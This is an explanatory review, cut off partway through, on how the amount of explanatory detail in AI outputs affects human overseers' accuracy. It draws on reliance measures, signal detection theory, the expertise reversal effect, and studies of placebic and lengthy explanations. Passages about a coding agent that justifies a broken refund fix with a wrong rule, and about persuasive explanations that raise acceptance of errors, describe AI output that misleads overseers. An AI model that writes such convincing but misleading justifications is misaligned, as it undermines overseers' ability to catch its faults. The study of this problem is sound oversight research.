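# How much explanatory detail helps people judge AI outputs

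## What an explanation is for, and how to tell whether it helped

AI systems now write software and answer medical questions, but a person usually still decides what happens to the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% of 86 deployed systems rely mainly on human evaluation. An overseer is the person who has to accept, reject or correct an AI output. The output often comes with supporting material, from two lines of justification to many pages of step-by-step reasoning. Explanatory detail is the amount of that material, measured in words, steps or arguments.

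How much explanatory detail an overseer should see is an open question. Research on teaching offers a possible answer in the expertise reversal effect, where detailed guidance helps beginners but can hinder people who already know the subject. This finding may not carry over, because judging an answer that may be wrong is a different task from learning a subject. To find out whether it does, we first need to define what "helps" means.

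### The overseer's task

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs software by itself) to fix the way an online shop calculates refunds. The programmer must then decide whether to use the changed code. It might work for every order the programmer tries but refund the wrong amount when a customer used a discount. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects like this one, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would expose a fault.

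What the programmer sees next to the code can take several forms:

- A bare answer is the changed code and nothing else.
- A justification is a text that the system writes afterwards, giving reasons why the change is right.
- A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that the model produced before its answer, often including ideas it tried and dropped.
- A reasoning summary is a shorter version of the trace for the user to read.
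- A critique points out possible faults, for instance that the agent never ran a discounted order.
- In a debate, two AI systems or two people argue for opposing answers (here "the fix works" and "the fix is broken") and the programmer acts as judge.

A bare answer has the least detail and a full trace or debate transcript usually has the most, though a justification can be one line or two pages long. Explanations also differ in whether they recommend a verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), members of the public judged whether AI output was true, and the AI-written explanations included a recommendation. The paper suggests that giving evidence without a recommended verdict might lead fewer people to accept errors.

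A justification also need not describe how the model really reached its answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies on this point but sets it aside because it studies how the text affects the reader. That seems the right choice for an overseer, since a justification could completely misdescribe how the model reached its answer and still lead the programmer to the faulty line.

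### Liking, trust, understanding and judgement

An explanation might lead the programmer to like it, trust the agent more, understand the agent better, or judge the code correctly. Studies have measured all four outcomes, and an explanation can easily achieve one without achieving the others.

How much people like an explanation is the weakest guide to whether it helped them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that tested designs meant to make people think harder before they went along with an AI. Participants performed best with the designs they liked least and trusted least.

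Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something a person does. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so trust and reliance may not change together. Trust can also have little to do with the quality of the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that someone may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

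Understanding a model is not the same as judging its outputs well, though it seems a better sign that an explanation helped. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Martens and colleagues turned technical explanations of a model's predictions into short stories. Users found the stories more convincing in at least 90% of cases, and their understanding of the model's reasoning tended to improve greatly, but the stories made no difference to whether users and the AI reached the same decision. A person can know which facts a model weighs when it predicts exam results and still not know whether its prediction for a particular student is right.

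Since the overseer's job is to reach a verdict, liking, trust and understanding matter here only so far as they lead to better verdicts.

### Four outcomes and five measures

An output is right or wrong, and the overseer accepts or rejects it. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

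Researchers usually measure the two kinds of mistake as rates, as *From Text to Trust* (2025) does. Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right outputs that they reject, so the two rates have different denominators.

The table simplifies real oversight in at least two ways. A long AI text can be partly right, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a single accept-or-reject measure doesn't capture when a reader adopts some parts and discards others. The table also leaves out what the overseer believed beforehand. A programmer who had already worked out the same fix isn't relying on the agent when they accept it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice.

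Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the most familiar measure, and 16 of those 22 experiments used some version of it. But a person can score well without judging anything. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of questions, where someone who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90%. Scoring the final answer instead of the verdict can also understate how well people judge, because the programmer may correctly reject a broken fix and then fail to write a working one. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) makes this point about accuracy with AI assistance, which can fail to show that people knew when not to use the AI.

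Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If the programmer claims to be 80% sure of each of a hundred verdicts, about eighty of them should be correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 instances, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. Their average confidence was higher in those 9 instances (6.15) than in the 4 where they disagreed (5.61), but 13 instances are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

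The remaining two measures, discrimination and the acceptance threshold, come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to oversight, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) develops the idea into a general framework. In this theory, every output gives the overseer an impression of correctness, strong or weak. Correct outputs make a stronger impression on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap, forming two bell curves when plotted. The overseer picks a point on the scale, the acceptance threshold, and accepts every output above it.

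Discrimination is how well the overseer tells right outputs from wrong ones, whatever their overall readiness to accept. In this picture it is the distance between the middles of the two curves in standard deviations, written d′ ("d-prime"), as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. One can estimate it from two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

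Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An overseer who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

The acceptance threshold is how readily the overseer says "correct", whether or not the output is correct. The usual measure is c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it for people who take advice from an AI. A person with a negative c tends to accept the advice, and one with a positive c tends to reject it.

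### How one explanation can both help and harm

Suppose one group of overseers judges a set of answers with short explanations, and a similar group judges the same answers with long ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 68% | 78% |
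| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 60% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| c | −0.14 | −0.90 |

The accuracy figures come from weighting the two groups of answers. If p is the share of answers that are right, then

accuracy = p × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the short explanation gives 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.68, and the long one gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. A researcher who ran this version would report that longer explanations help by ten points. With an AI that is right half the time, the figures are 0.65 and 0.60, so the researcher would report that longer explanations do harm, even though the overseers behaved the same way in both versions. The two explanations give equal accuracy when the AI is right 60% of the time, because the extra right answers that people accept then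 balance the extra wrong ones.

The longer explanation made people more likely to say "correct" but no better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Discrimination (d′) was z(70%) − z(40%) = 0.524 + 0.253 ≈ 0.78 with the short explanation and z(90%) − z(70%) = 1.282 − 0.524 ≈ 0.76 with the long one.

The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 30 points to 20 with hardly any loss of discrimination, because the same distance in standard deviations covers fewer percentage points near the top of the scale. The conclusion that "only the threshold moved" therefore assumes two bell curves of equal width. For the same reason, a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight still depends on the threshold. Zhu and colleagues propose such a score, which also balances answers that are easy and hard to judge without a justification, and it handles the person who accepts everything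 well. But a plain average of accuracy on right and wrong answers would still fall from 65% to 60% here, with hardly any change in d′.

With a third explanation, people accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.37. At p = 80% its accuracy is 78%, the same as for the long explanation, so researchers could not tell the two apart from an experiment run only at that level. At p = 50% its accuracy is 75%, compared with 60% for the long explanation. The third explanation improves discrimination instead of only shifting the threshold, and its accuracy is ten points higher than the short explanation's however often the AI is wrong.

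Shifting people's threshold for accepting AI answers can still help. In one of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 51% accurate and the AI was 87% accurate, so they would have done much better by taking more of its advice. Whether a shift helps depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Out of 1,000 answers at p = 80%, overseers with the short explanation reject 240 right answers and accept 80 wrong ones, while those with the long explanation reject 80 right answers and accept 140 wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the short explanation is the better choice, even though overseers are ten percentage points less accurate with it. That ratio is plausible for a shop that pays out refunds automatically. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*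 (2024) formally separates two kinds of loss, one from relying too much or too little overall and one from failing to tell the cases apart.

### What real experiments look like through these measures

The experiment by Marusich and colleagues resembles the invented example. They asked 320 people to predict, with an AI's help, whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also read an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong predictions, and accuracy did not change significantly. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so the gains and losses from a lower threshold for accepting its predictions could plausibly have cancelled out. But the effect on reliance was small, and an exploratory analysis weakly suggested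 that the more persuasive explanations may also have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Berger and colleagues looked at 16 conditions in which an AI explained its advice and found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or threshold. Discrimination was already poor in their ten datasets without explanations. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4 by the formula above.

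Explanations helped more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with four kinds of AI support. Those who read explanations from a language model agreed with right predictions most often (89.2%) and also recovered from wrong ones most often, though still less than half the time (47.5%). Being more willing to accept the AI's predictions could not by itself improve both rates, so the explanations seem to have given people something to check the answer against. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the prediction.

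### Why the AI's error rate matters so much

A result such as "longer explanations improved accuracy by ten points" therefore means little unless the reader knows how often the AI in the study was wrong. Many experiments set the error rate near one half. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also used LSAT questions and, according to Marusich and colleagues, made the AI's advice equally likely to be right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues showed 19 undergraduates answers to competition mathematics problems, 20 of them right and 20 wrong. The students judged 83.6% correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw a justification, a difference of about four judgements out of 152 in each condition.

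Studies include so many AI errors mainly because overreliance can only be measured on wrong answers, and an accurate AI gives few of them. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had people search 120 images for a letter T while a mock AI drew a box around its guess. When the mock AI was right 95% of the time, it made only six errors, two of each type. The researchers dropped that accuracy level from their next experiment because it left too few errors to compare. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* gives the same reason for planting extra mistakes in the reports that people and AI models had to proofread. The real error rate was 14.6%, and raising it allowed an efficient comparison with a limited sample. Making half of the AI's answers wrong also means that someone who accepts every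 answer scores only 50%, which is another advantage.

Deployed systems tend to be wrong less often than that. The AI was right 77% of the time across Berger and colleagues' datasets, and many systems do better. A reader can recalculate accuracy for a different error rate if the study reports separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The result is only a first approximation, because people also behave differently when errors are rare.

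The clearest evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work, where about 1% of cases were then positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, with half of the cases positive, they missed 12%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to a shifted threshold, though the clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways. They say nobody runs the rare condition in a laboratory because the radiologists would have to read thousands of normal images. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found the same pattern in students who sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of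 the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven judgements missed even more.

There is less evidence on rare AI errors, but it supports the same conclusion. In an experiment by Matzen and colleagues, a mock AI sometimes boxed the wrong letter. People could notice the error just by looking inside the box, yet they overlooked such errors more often when the AI was right 95% of the time than when it was right 50% of the time. A follow-up comparing 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy found only a trend in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. Experiments in which the AI is right half the time may therefore underestimate how often overseers will accept errors from a very accurate system.

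Some people who oversee an accurate system still see many errors, because their organisation lets the AI handle the cases where it is confident and sends them only the rest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave 122 such cases to human participants, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them, or 62%. At that error rate, an explanation that only makes people more willing to accept the AI's answers will lower their accuracy. Participants who saw the model's outputs directly adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

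## Why detailed guidance helps beginners and can hinder experts

*The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003), a review of teaching experiments, gave the effect its name. The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which describes how the limits of working memory affect learning. Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, and cognitive load is the demand a task makes on it.

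### How guidance turns into extra work

People can handle only about four chunks of new information at a time, and they lose almost all of it after about twenty seconds unless they rehearse it, as Kuldas, Satyen and colleagues (2014) report in *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning*. Long-term memory holds far more, and it stores knowledge in schemas, organised structures that a person can recall and use as a single unit. For example, someone who already knows the answer to 25 × 4 will find it easier to work out 25 × 25 × 4 in their head (Kalyuga, 2018, *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*).

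The load a task puts on working memory depends on how many things a person has to consider together, which the theory calls element interactivity. *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect* (Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2016) contrasts learning the chemical symbols with solving x − 3 = 2. Learning the symbols takes a long time because there are many of them, but the load is low because a student can learn H for hydrogen without thinking about Cu for copper. The equation is short, but a beginner has to keep every symbol and the relations between them in mind at once. Someone who knows algebra can treat the whole equation as one familiar item.

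Some of the load comes from the subject itself (intrinsic load) and some from the way a teacher presents it (extraneous load). The two add up, and learning suffers when the total exceeds what working memory can hold. A beginner who has to solve the equation without help will search by trial and error, which uses up working memory. A worked example shows a problem with every step of its solution, so the beginner doesn't have to search. The written steps stand in for the schema the beginner doesn't have yet.

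A student who already knows the method could solve the same equation from memory. When given a worked example, they read each step and match it against the procedure they know. The steps are redundant, which in this theory means that they repeat what the learner already knows or add something the learner doesn't need. Reading them takes up working memory without teaching the student anything.

This account easily explains why guidance stops helping, but not so easily why it would do harm. Schemas lighten the task, so a knowledgeable student should have enough spare capacity for a few unnecessary sentences. Chen and colleagues themselves hold that differences between teaching methods disappear once expertise has made the material simple enough. Guidance would do harm only if matching the text against existing knowledge took more capacity than the student had to spare, or if the text displaced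 something more useful that the student would otherwise do. Both explanations have some experimental support.

### Experiments that added text

*Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, 1998) reports three early experiments on whether to add explanatory text to diagrams. The experiments followed technical apprentices through intensive training, from beginners to people who knew a narrow area of engineering well. Beginners did better with explanatory text placed inside the diagram. As the apprentices learned more, they did better with the diagram alone. Their ratings of how demanding the materials were suggested that the diagram alone was also easier to process for those who knew more.

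Two years later the same researchers repeated the comparison with spoken explanations of mechanical engineering diagrams. Beginners learned more with the narration, but after several training sessions the same kind of narration interfered with their learning. Following people as their knowledge grew avoided a problem with comparing strong and weak students, who might also have differed in ability or interest.

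In later experiments, researchers produced "experts" much faster. Rey and Fischer (2012), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, randomly assigned 93 students to groups that learned about statistical data analysis. Some students received an introductory text with extra examples and illustrations, and they counted as the "experts." Half of each group then also received written explanations. The explanations helped the novices, while the "experts" did better without them. This reversal appeared on questions that asked students to apply the material to something new, but not on questions that tested what they remembered.

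An experiment on Shakespeare probably comes closest to the overseer's situation. Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2010) gave readers extracts from the plays with a modern English explanation under every line. Readers who knew little about Shakespeare understood more this way, and experts understood less. Kalyuga reports that the experts found the annotated version more demanding because they couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretation, which distracted them from the play. Kalyuga writes that the comparison group read only the original text, whereas Chen and colleagues write that it had the same explanations as footnotes. If Chen and colleagues are right, the experiment tested where explanations are placed, not how much explanation readers get.

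### Worked examples and texts with gaps

Another group of experiments compared worked examples with letting students find the solution themselves. In 2001 Kalyuga and colleagues taught apprentices to write switching equations for relay circuits (electrical circuits in which one switch controls another). The apprentices learned more from worked examples at first, but after more training they learned more by exploring on their own. Chen and colleagues list similar results from coordinate geometry, algebra and statistics. In the statistics experiment, students with little knowledge learned most from worked examples that contained complete arguments, while students with more knowledge learned most when they had to write the arguments themselves.

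Van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer (2008) tested something closer to explanatory detail by comparing worked examples that showed only the steps with examples that also gave the reason for each step. Students studied two rounds of examples, in every possible sequence of the two types. The groups did not differ at first. After the second round, students who had moved from examples with reasons to examples without them did better than students who got the reasons both times. The reasons seem to have stopped being useful once students had understood them.

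The order in which students see a problem and its solution also seems to matter. In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues taught circuit analysis by showing the example before the problem, showing it after, or gradually removing steps. They found no overall difference between the three methods, but students who knew little benefited most when the example came first. Kuldas and colleagues describe the opposite result for students who knew more, who learned better by trying the problem first because they then used the example to find their mistakes.

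McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better*, gave school students one of four versions of a science text, which differed in how clearly each sentence connected to the next and how clearly the sections fitted together. Students who knew little about the subject benefited from the most connected text, while those who knew more benefited from the least connected one. The researchers argue that gaps in the least connected text forced knowledgeable readers to work out the missing links themselves. Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) suggests creating such gaps by leaving out words like "therefore" so that students have to draw the connection.

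The benefit for knowledgeable readers appeared mainly when students had to draw inferences, solve problems or sort concepts, which requires understanding the subject of the text. It did not show up in the same way when they had to recall the text or answer questions about what it said. The tests of deeper understanding are more relevant here because an overseer has to find out whether a claim is true, and remembering the explanation helps little with that.

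The experiments with worked examples and texts with gaps fit the idea that guidance displaces useful practice. Students who read a solution miss the practice they would get from solving the problem or filling the gap themselves. This would produce the same results even if the students had working memory to spare.

### Is it load or boredom?

A knowledgeable student may also do worse with detailed guidance because they stop trying. In the motivational account that Kuldas and colleagues set out, people put in effort when a task looks hard but possible. An animation without explanation can frustrate a beginner into giving up, while the same animation with a full explanation can be so easy for an advanced student that they stop paying attention. Detailed guidance would then help the beginner and harm the advanced student even if neither ran out of working memory.

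Rey and Buchwald (2011), in *The expertise reversal effect: cognitive load and motivational explanations*, tested the two accounts against each other. The 104 students said they had no experience with gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The researchers first taught half of them about the topic to make them "experts". Then everyone spent about half an hour on animated lessons, with or without additional text. Novices who got the text scored higher at both remembering and applying the material, while "experts" who got it scored lower at both.

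The students also filled in questionnaires about cognitive load and four aspects of motivation: interest, challenge, anxiety and how likely they thought they were to succeed. Rey and Buchwald concluded that differences in load explained the reversal better than differences in overall motivation. But the answers about likely success overlapped with those about load, and Kuldas and colleagues point out that the two scales contain nearly the same questions. Students who say the task was difficult may be describing the same experience as students who say they doubt they'll succeed. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that boredom fully explains the reversal, but boredom and cognitive load could both contribute to it.

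One field study does show motivation changing. Nückles and colleagues (2010) had university students write learning journals over a semester, some of them with prompts that suggested what to write about. The prompts helped at the beginning. In the second half of the semester, according to Kalyuga, the two groups learned equally well, but the students with prompts were less motivated and put in less effort. (Chen and colleagues describe the same study as a full reversal, which seems too strong if the learning outcomes were equal.)

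The cause matters for oversight because the remedies differ. If the cause is cognitive load, a shorter explanation should help a knowledgeable overseer, especially on complex cases. If the cause is boredom, cutting the text may achieve little, because a reviewer who reads hundreds of explanations can get just as bored when they are short.

### How large the effect is

Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), which covered 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. An effect size expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. It is usually written d, which is different from the d′ that measures discrimination.

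| | Which amount of support was better | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Learners who knew little | High support | d = 0.505 |
| Learners who knew more | Low support | d = −0.428 |

If test scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.505 means that the average beginner with high support scores above about 69% of beginners with low support. Among learners who knew more, the average student with low support scores above about 67% of those with high support. Both effects are medium-sized by the field's usual standards, and the harm to knowledgeable learners is nearly as large as the benefit to beginners. Several of the individual experiments found only that the benefit disappeared for more knowledgeable learners, so the combined result is stronger than one might expect.

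The effect was larger in older students and largest in higher education. This is encouraging for applying it to overseers, since most of them are adults. The effect was smaller in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies were in primary schools.

These averages combine many kinds of support, including worked examples, journal-writing prompts, explanatory text, and an animated character on the screen. The animated character helped students who knew little and hindered those who knew more. Only some of these kinds of support resemble a longer explanation next to an AI's answer, so an average of −0.428 across all of them may overstate or understate the effect of extra text alone.

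Trypke, Stebner and Wirth (2023), in *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, reviewed 63 studies of redundant material and found that it doesn't always do harm. Hearing a narration and being able to read the same words helped students in five of the seven studies that tested it, mainly students with little prior knowledge. Adding text to a picture usually did harm. In one experiment, participants seemed to learn to ignore written text that had nothing to do with the task. Trypke and colleagues also concluded that people benefit from setting their own pace. An overseer reading an explanation on a screen can usually skip ahead, which the apprentices who listened to a narration could not easily do. Extra text may therefore do less harm in oversight, although the Shakespeare experts could also have skipped the notes and read them anyway.

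Not every recent experiment has found the reversal. In *Rethinking pre-training*, Gorbunova, Kapuza and colleagues (2025) gave 136 university students a glossary and a map of concepts before a set of problems. They expected students who already knew the subject to find this preparation redundant. Instead, both these students and the less knowledgeable ones reported less extraneous load when they moved on to the problems. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the study had no comparison group that skipped the preparation. The knowledge test was also easy, with an average score of 6.3 out of 8, so the two groups may not have differed much in what they knew.

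### Who counts as an expert

The "experts" in these experiments are mostly students who know somewhat more than other students. Rey and Buchwald's experts had received some instruction shortly before. Gorbunova and colleagues counted anyone who answered at least six of eight questions correctly. Kalyuga says the word refers to narrow knowledge of a particular task, not professional expertise. In a full reversal, the teaching method that suits novices better suits more knowledgeable learners worse, but Kalyuga adds that the more knowledgeable learners usually still outperform the novices under every method.

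It is risky to apply results from experiments with slightly better-informed students to a radiologist with twenty years of practice. A student who has just learned a method may still need much of their working memory to use it, so extra text gets in the way. A radiologist who recognises a fracture at a glance may have enough capacity left to read a paragraph of explanation easily. But they may also find the paragraph more irritating and read it less carefully. The student experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

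The narrow definition of expertise is still useful. A senior programmer who has never worked on an online shop may have less expertise in refund rules than the junior colleague who wrote them last month. If the teaching research applies at all, the amount of explanation should depend on what the overseer knows about the case at hand, and a job title is a poor guide to that.

### Why judging differs from learning

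Nearly all of these experiments measured what people could do after the guidance was gone, whereas an overseer has to judge an output with the explanation still in view. This difference weakens the case for applying the findings to oversight, most of all for the worked-example studies. Apprentices who explored relay circuits on their own got better at them, and the practice helped them in the test. Such practice doesn't help a programmer who has to accept or reject a fix this afternoon. It could still matter over a longer period, because someone who reviews code for a year also learns from it, and may learn less if the AI always explains everything.

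The experiments with added text should transfer better, because the proposed mechanism operates while people read, and working memory is just as limited when they judge as when they learn. Judging a fix probably also has high element interactivity, because the programmer has to keep in mind the shop's refund rule, the code's actual behavior, and the behavior described in the explanation. According to cognitive load theory, unnecessary text is most likely to do harm under these conditions.

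A much larger difference is that the guidance in teaching experiments is normally correct, because teachers choose worked examples that work. A beginner who believes every line will learn the right method, so there is no reason for the experiments to measure whether beginners can tell good guidance from bad. An AI's explanation may be wrong, and a beginner has little to compare it with. Suppose the coding agent writes that a refund should equal the item's listed price, because discounts apply to the order as a whole. An overseer new to the shop's rules would accept this wrong rule as useful background, then find that the code follows it perfectly. The explanation would stand in for the schema the overseer lacks, just as guidance does in the experiments, and lead them to accept a broken fix.

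Some research on teaching covers guidance that is wrong. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers on examples that contain mistakes.

*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* reports that learners benefited more from examples containing errors when someone explained the error or prompted them to explain it themselves than when they got neither. But a teacher can only explain an error after finding it, and the person judging an AI output still has to find any errors. Prompting that person to explain a step is more promising, because nobody needs to know in advance whether the step is right.

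A teacher can safely remove a step that a student already knows, but when an overseer is checking an AI's work, a familiar step is redundant only if the AI got it right, and the overseer can't know that before reading it. The Shakespeare experts did worse because they kept checking the notes against their own knowledge. This was a distraction in a reading lesson, but it is what someone should do when deciding whether the notes are correct.

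Suppose an explanation has 40 steps, one of which is wrong, and a knowledgeable programmer could have supplied 30 of them without help. If the error is equally likely to be in any step, a version that leaves out those 30 steps will also leave out the error three times out of four. Errors may cluster in the unfamiliar steps, which would make the shorter version safer. But with the full version, the programmer has to read up to 39 correct steps to find the wrong one, and may be skimming by then.

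The finding that gaps help knowledgeable readers may not carry over to AI outputs either. Readers who fill a gap in a textbook supply a link the author had in mind, but in an AI's argument they may supply a valid link where the AI had made an invalid one or none at all. The argument then looks better than it is, especially to readers who know enough to repair it.

### What this predicts for overseers

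Cognitive load theory still leads to some predictions about oversight, but they are much firmer for right outputs than for wrong ones.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer knows little about the case | Detail should help them follow the answer and reject it less often by mistake | Detail may supply the knowledge needed to notice the fault, or make the fault look reasonable |
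| Overseer knows a lot about the case | Detail should cost time and attention and add little | Detail may expose the faulty step, or bury it among correct ones |

The guidance in teaching experiments is correct, so these experiments resemble cases where the AI's output is right. They suggest that more detail should reduce underreliance (rejecting right outputs) among beginners. They don't settle how detail affects overreliance (accepting wrong outputs), so they can't show whether it helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones or just makes them more willing to accept any output.

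The theory also suggests that harm to knowledgeable overseers should be easiest to find in complex cases where the text repeats what they know and they can't easily skip it. They should take longer and report more mental effort, and this could happen even when their verdicts are no worse. It is also an open question how much someone has to know before extra detail starts to hurt, since the teaching experiments mostly compare two levels of knowledge and don't locate the threshold. An experiment on oversight would have to vary the overseer's knowledge, the amount of detail and the correctness of the output together. If it used only correct outputs, it would repeat the teaching research, and if it left out the overseer's knowledge, a benefit to beginners and a harm to experts could cancel out and look like no effect.

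## How the length of an explanation changes confidence

An explanation can change an overseer's verdict without teaching them anything. If the coding agent adds two pages about how it fixed the refunds, the programmer may become more confident in the fix simply because the explanation is long. The teaching experiments didn't test for this effect.

### Why length can pass for quality

Checking an argument takes effort and knowledge, and people who lack either tend to judge by features that are easier to see. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* lists fluency, or how smoothly a text reads, among these features. Someone who follows every sentence easily can mistakenly believe they know whether the argument is sound. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so fluency gives an overseer very little evidence that an answer is correct. A longer explanation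 supplies more fluent text, which may raise confidence, but one that is hard to follow could easily lower it.

People may also take length as a sign of effort. A colleague who writes two pages about a fix has probably thought about it longer than one who writes two lines, but a language model can write two pages about a broken fix as easily as about a working one. The closest evidence is about waiting time. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants found answers more thoughtful when they took 9 to 20 seconds to arrive than when they took 2 seconds. Their trust in the answers barely changed, so apparent effort may improve people's impression of an answer without making them rely on it more.

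### Explanations with nothing in them

If giving any reason can persuade people, then a reason with no content should work too. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues tested this at a library copier. A researcher asked people to let them go first. When the request was for only a few pages, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier.

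Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea on 30 people with a mock nutrition app, which recommended meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who read empty explanations and all ten who read real ones. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions mentioned that the mother liked salad least. Nobody without an explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Groups of ten are too small to establish much, and everyone had a background in IT, but the result is interesting because the study recorded what people chose as well as their questionnaire answers.

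A larger experiment had more mixed results. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. Everyone saw the correct age after each practice answer. One group also read useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another read empty explanations, which only repeated that claiming at 70 pays most in the long run. A third read none. In a later test without help, people who had read useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for empty explanations and 2.87 for none. The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, so their satisfaction couldn't be used to tell which explanations had taught people something. But people who read empty explanations were no more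 satisfied with the practice session than people who read none, which the researchers had not expected.

Other experiments found that explanations can lower trust. Participants in Nourani, Kabir and colleagues' *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019) underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to people. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that plan from explicit beliefs and goals, and found that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation. It suggests that the explanations may have been too long or too complex. Stakes probably matter too, because Langer's team found that people accept empty reasons more readily when the consequences are small. An explanation therefore seems to raise trust when it looks like a sensible reason and the reader has no strong motive to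 examine it, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Longer explanations of the same answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of explanations directly, whereas the experiments above compared different kinds of explanation, or an explanation with none. Across two experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words.

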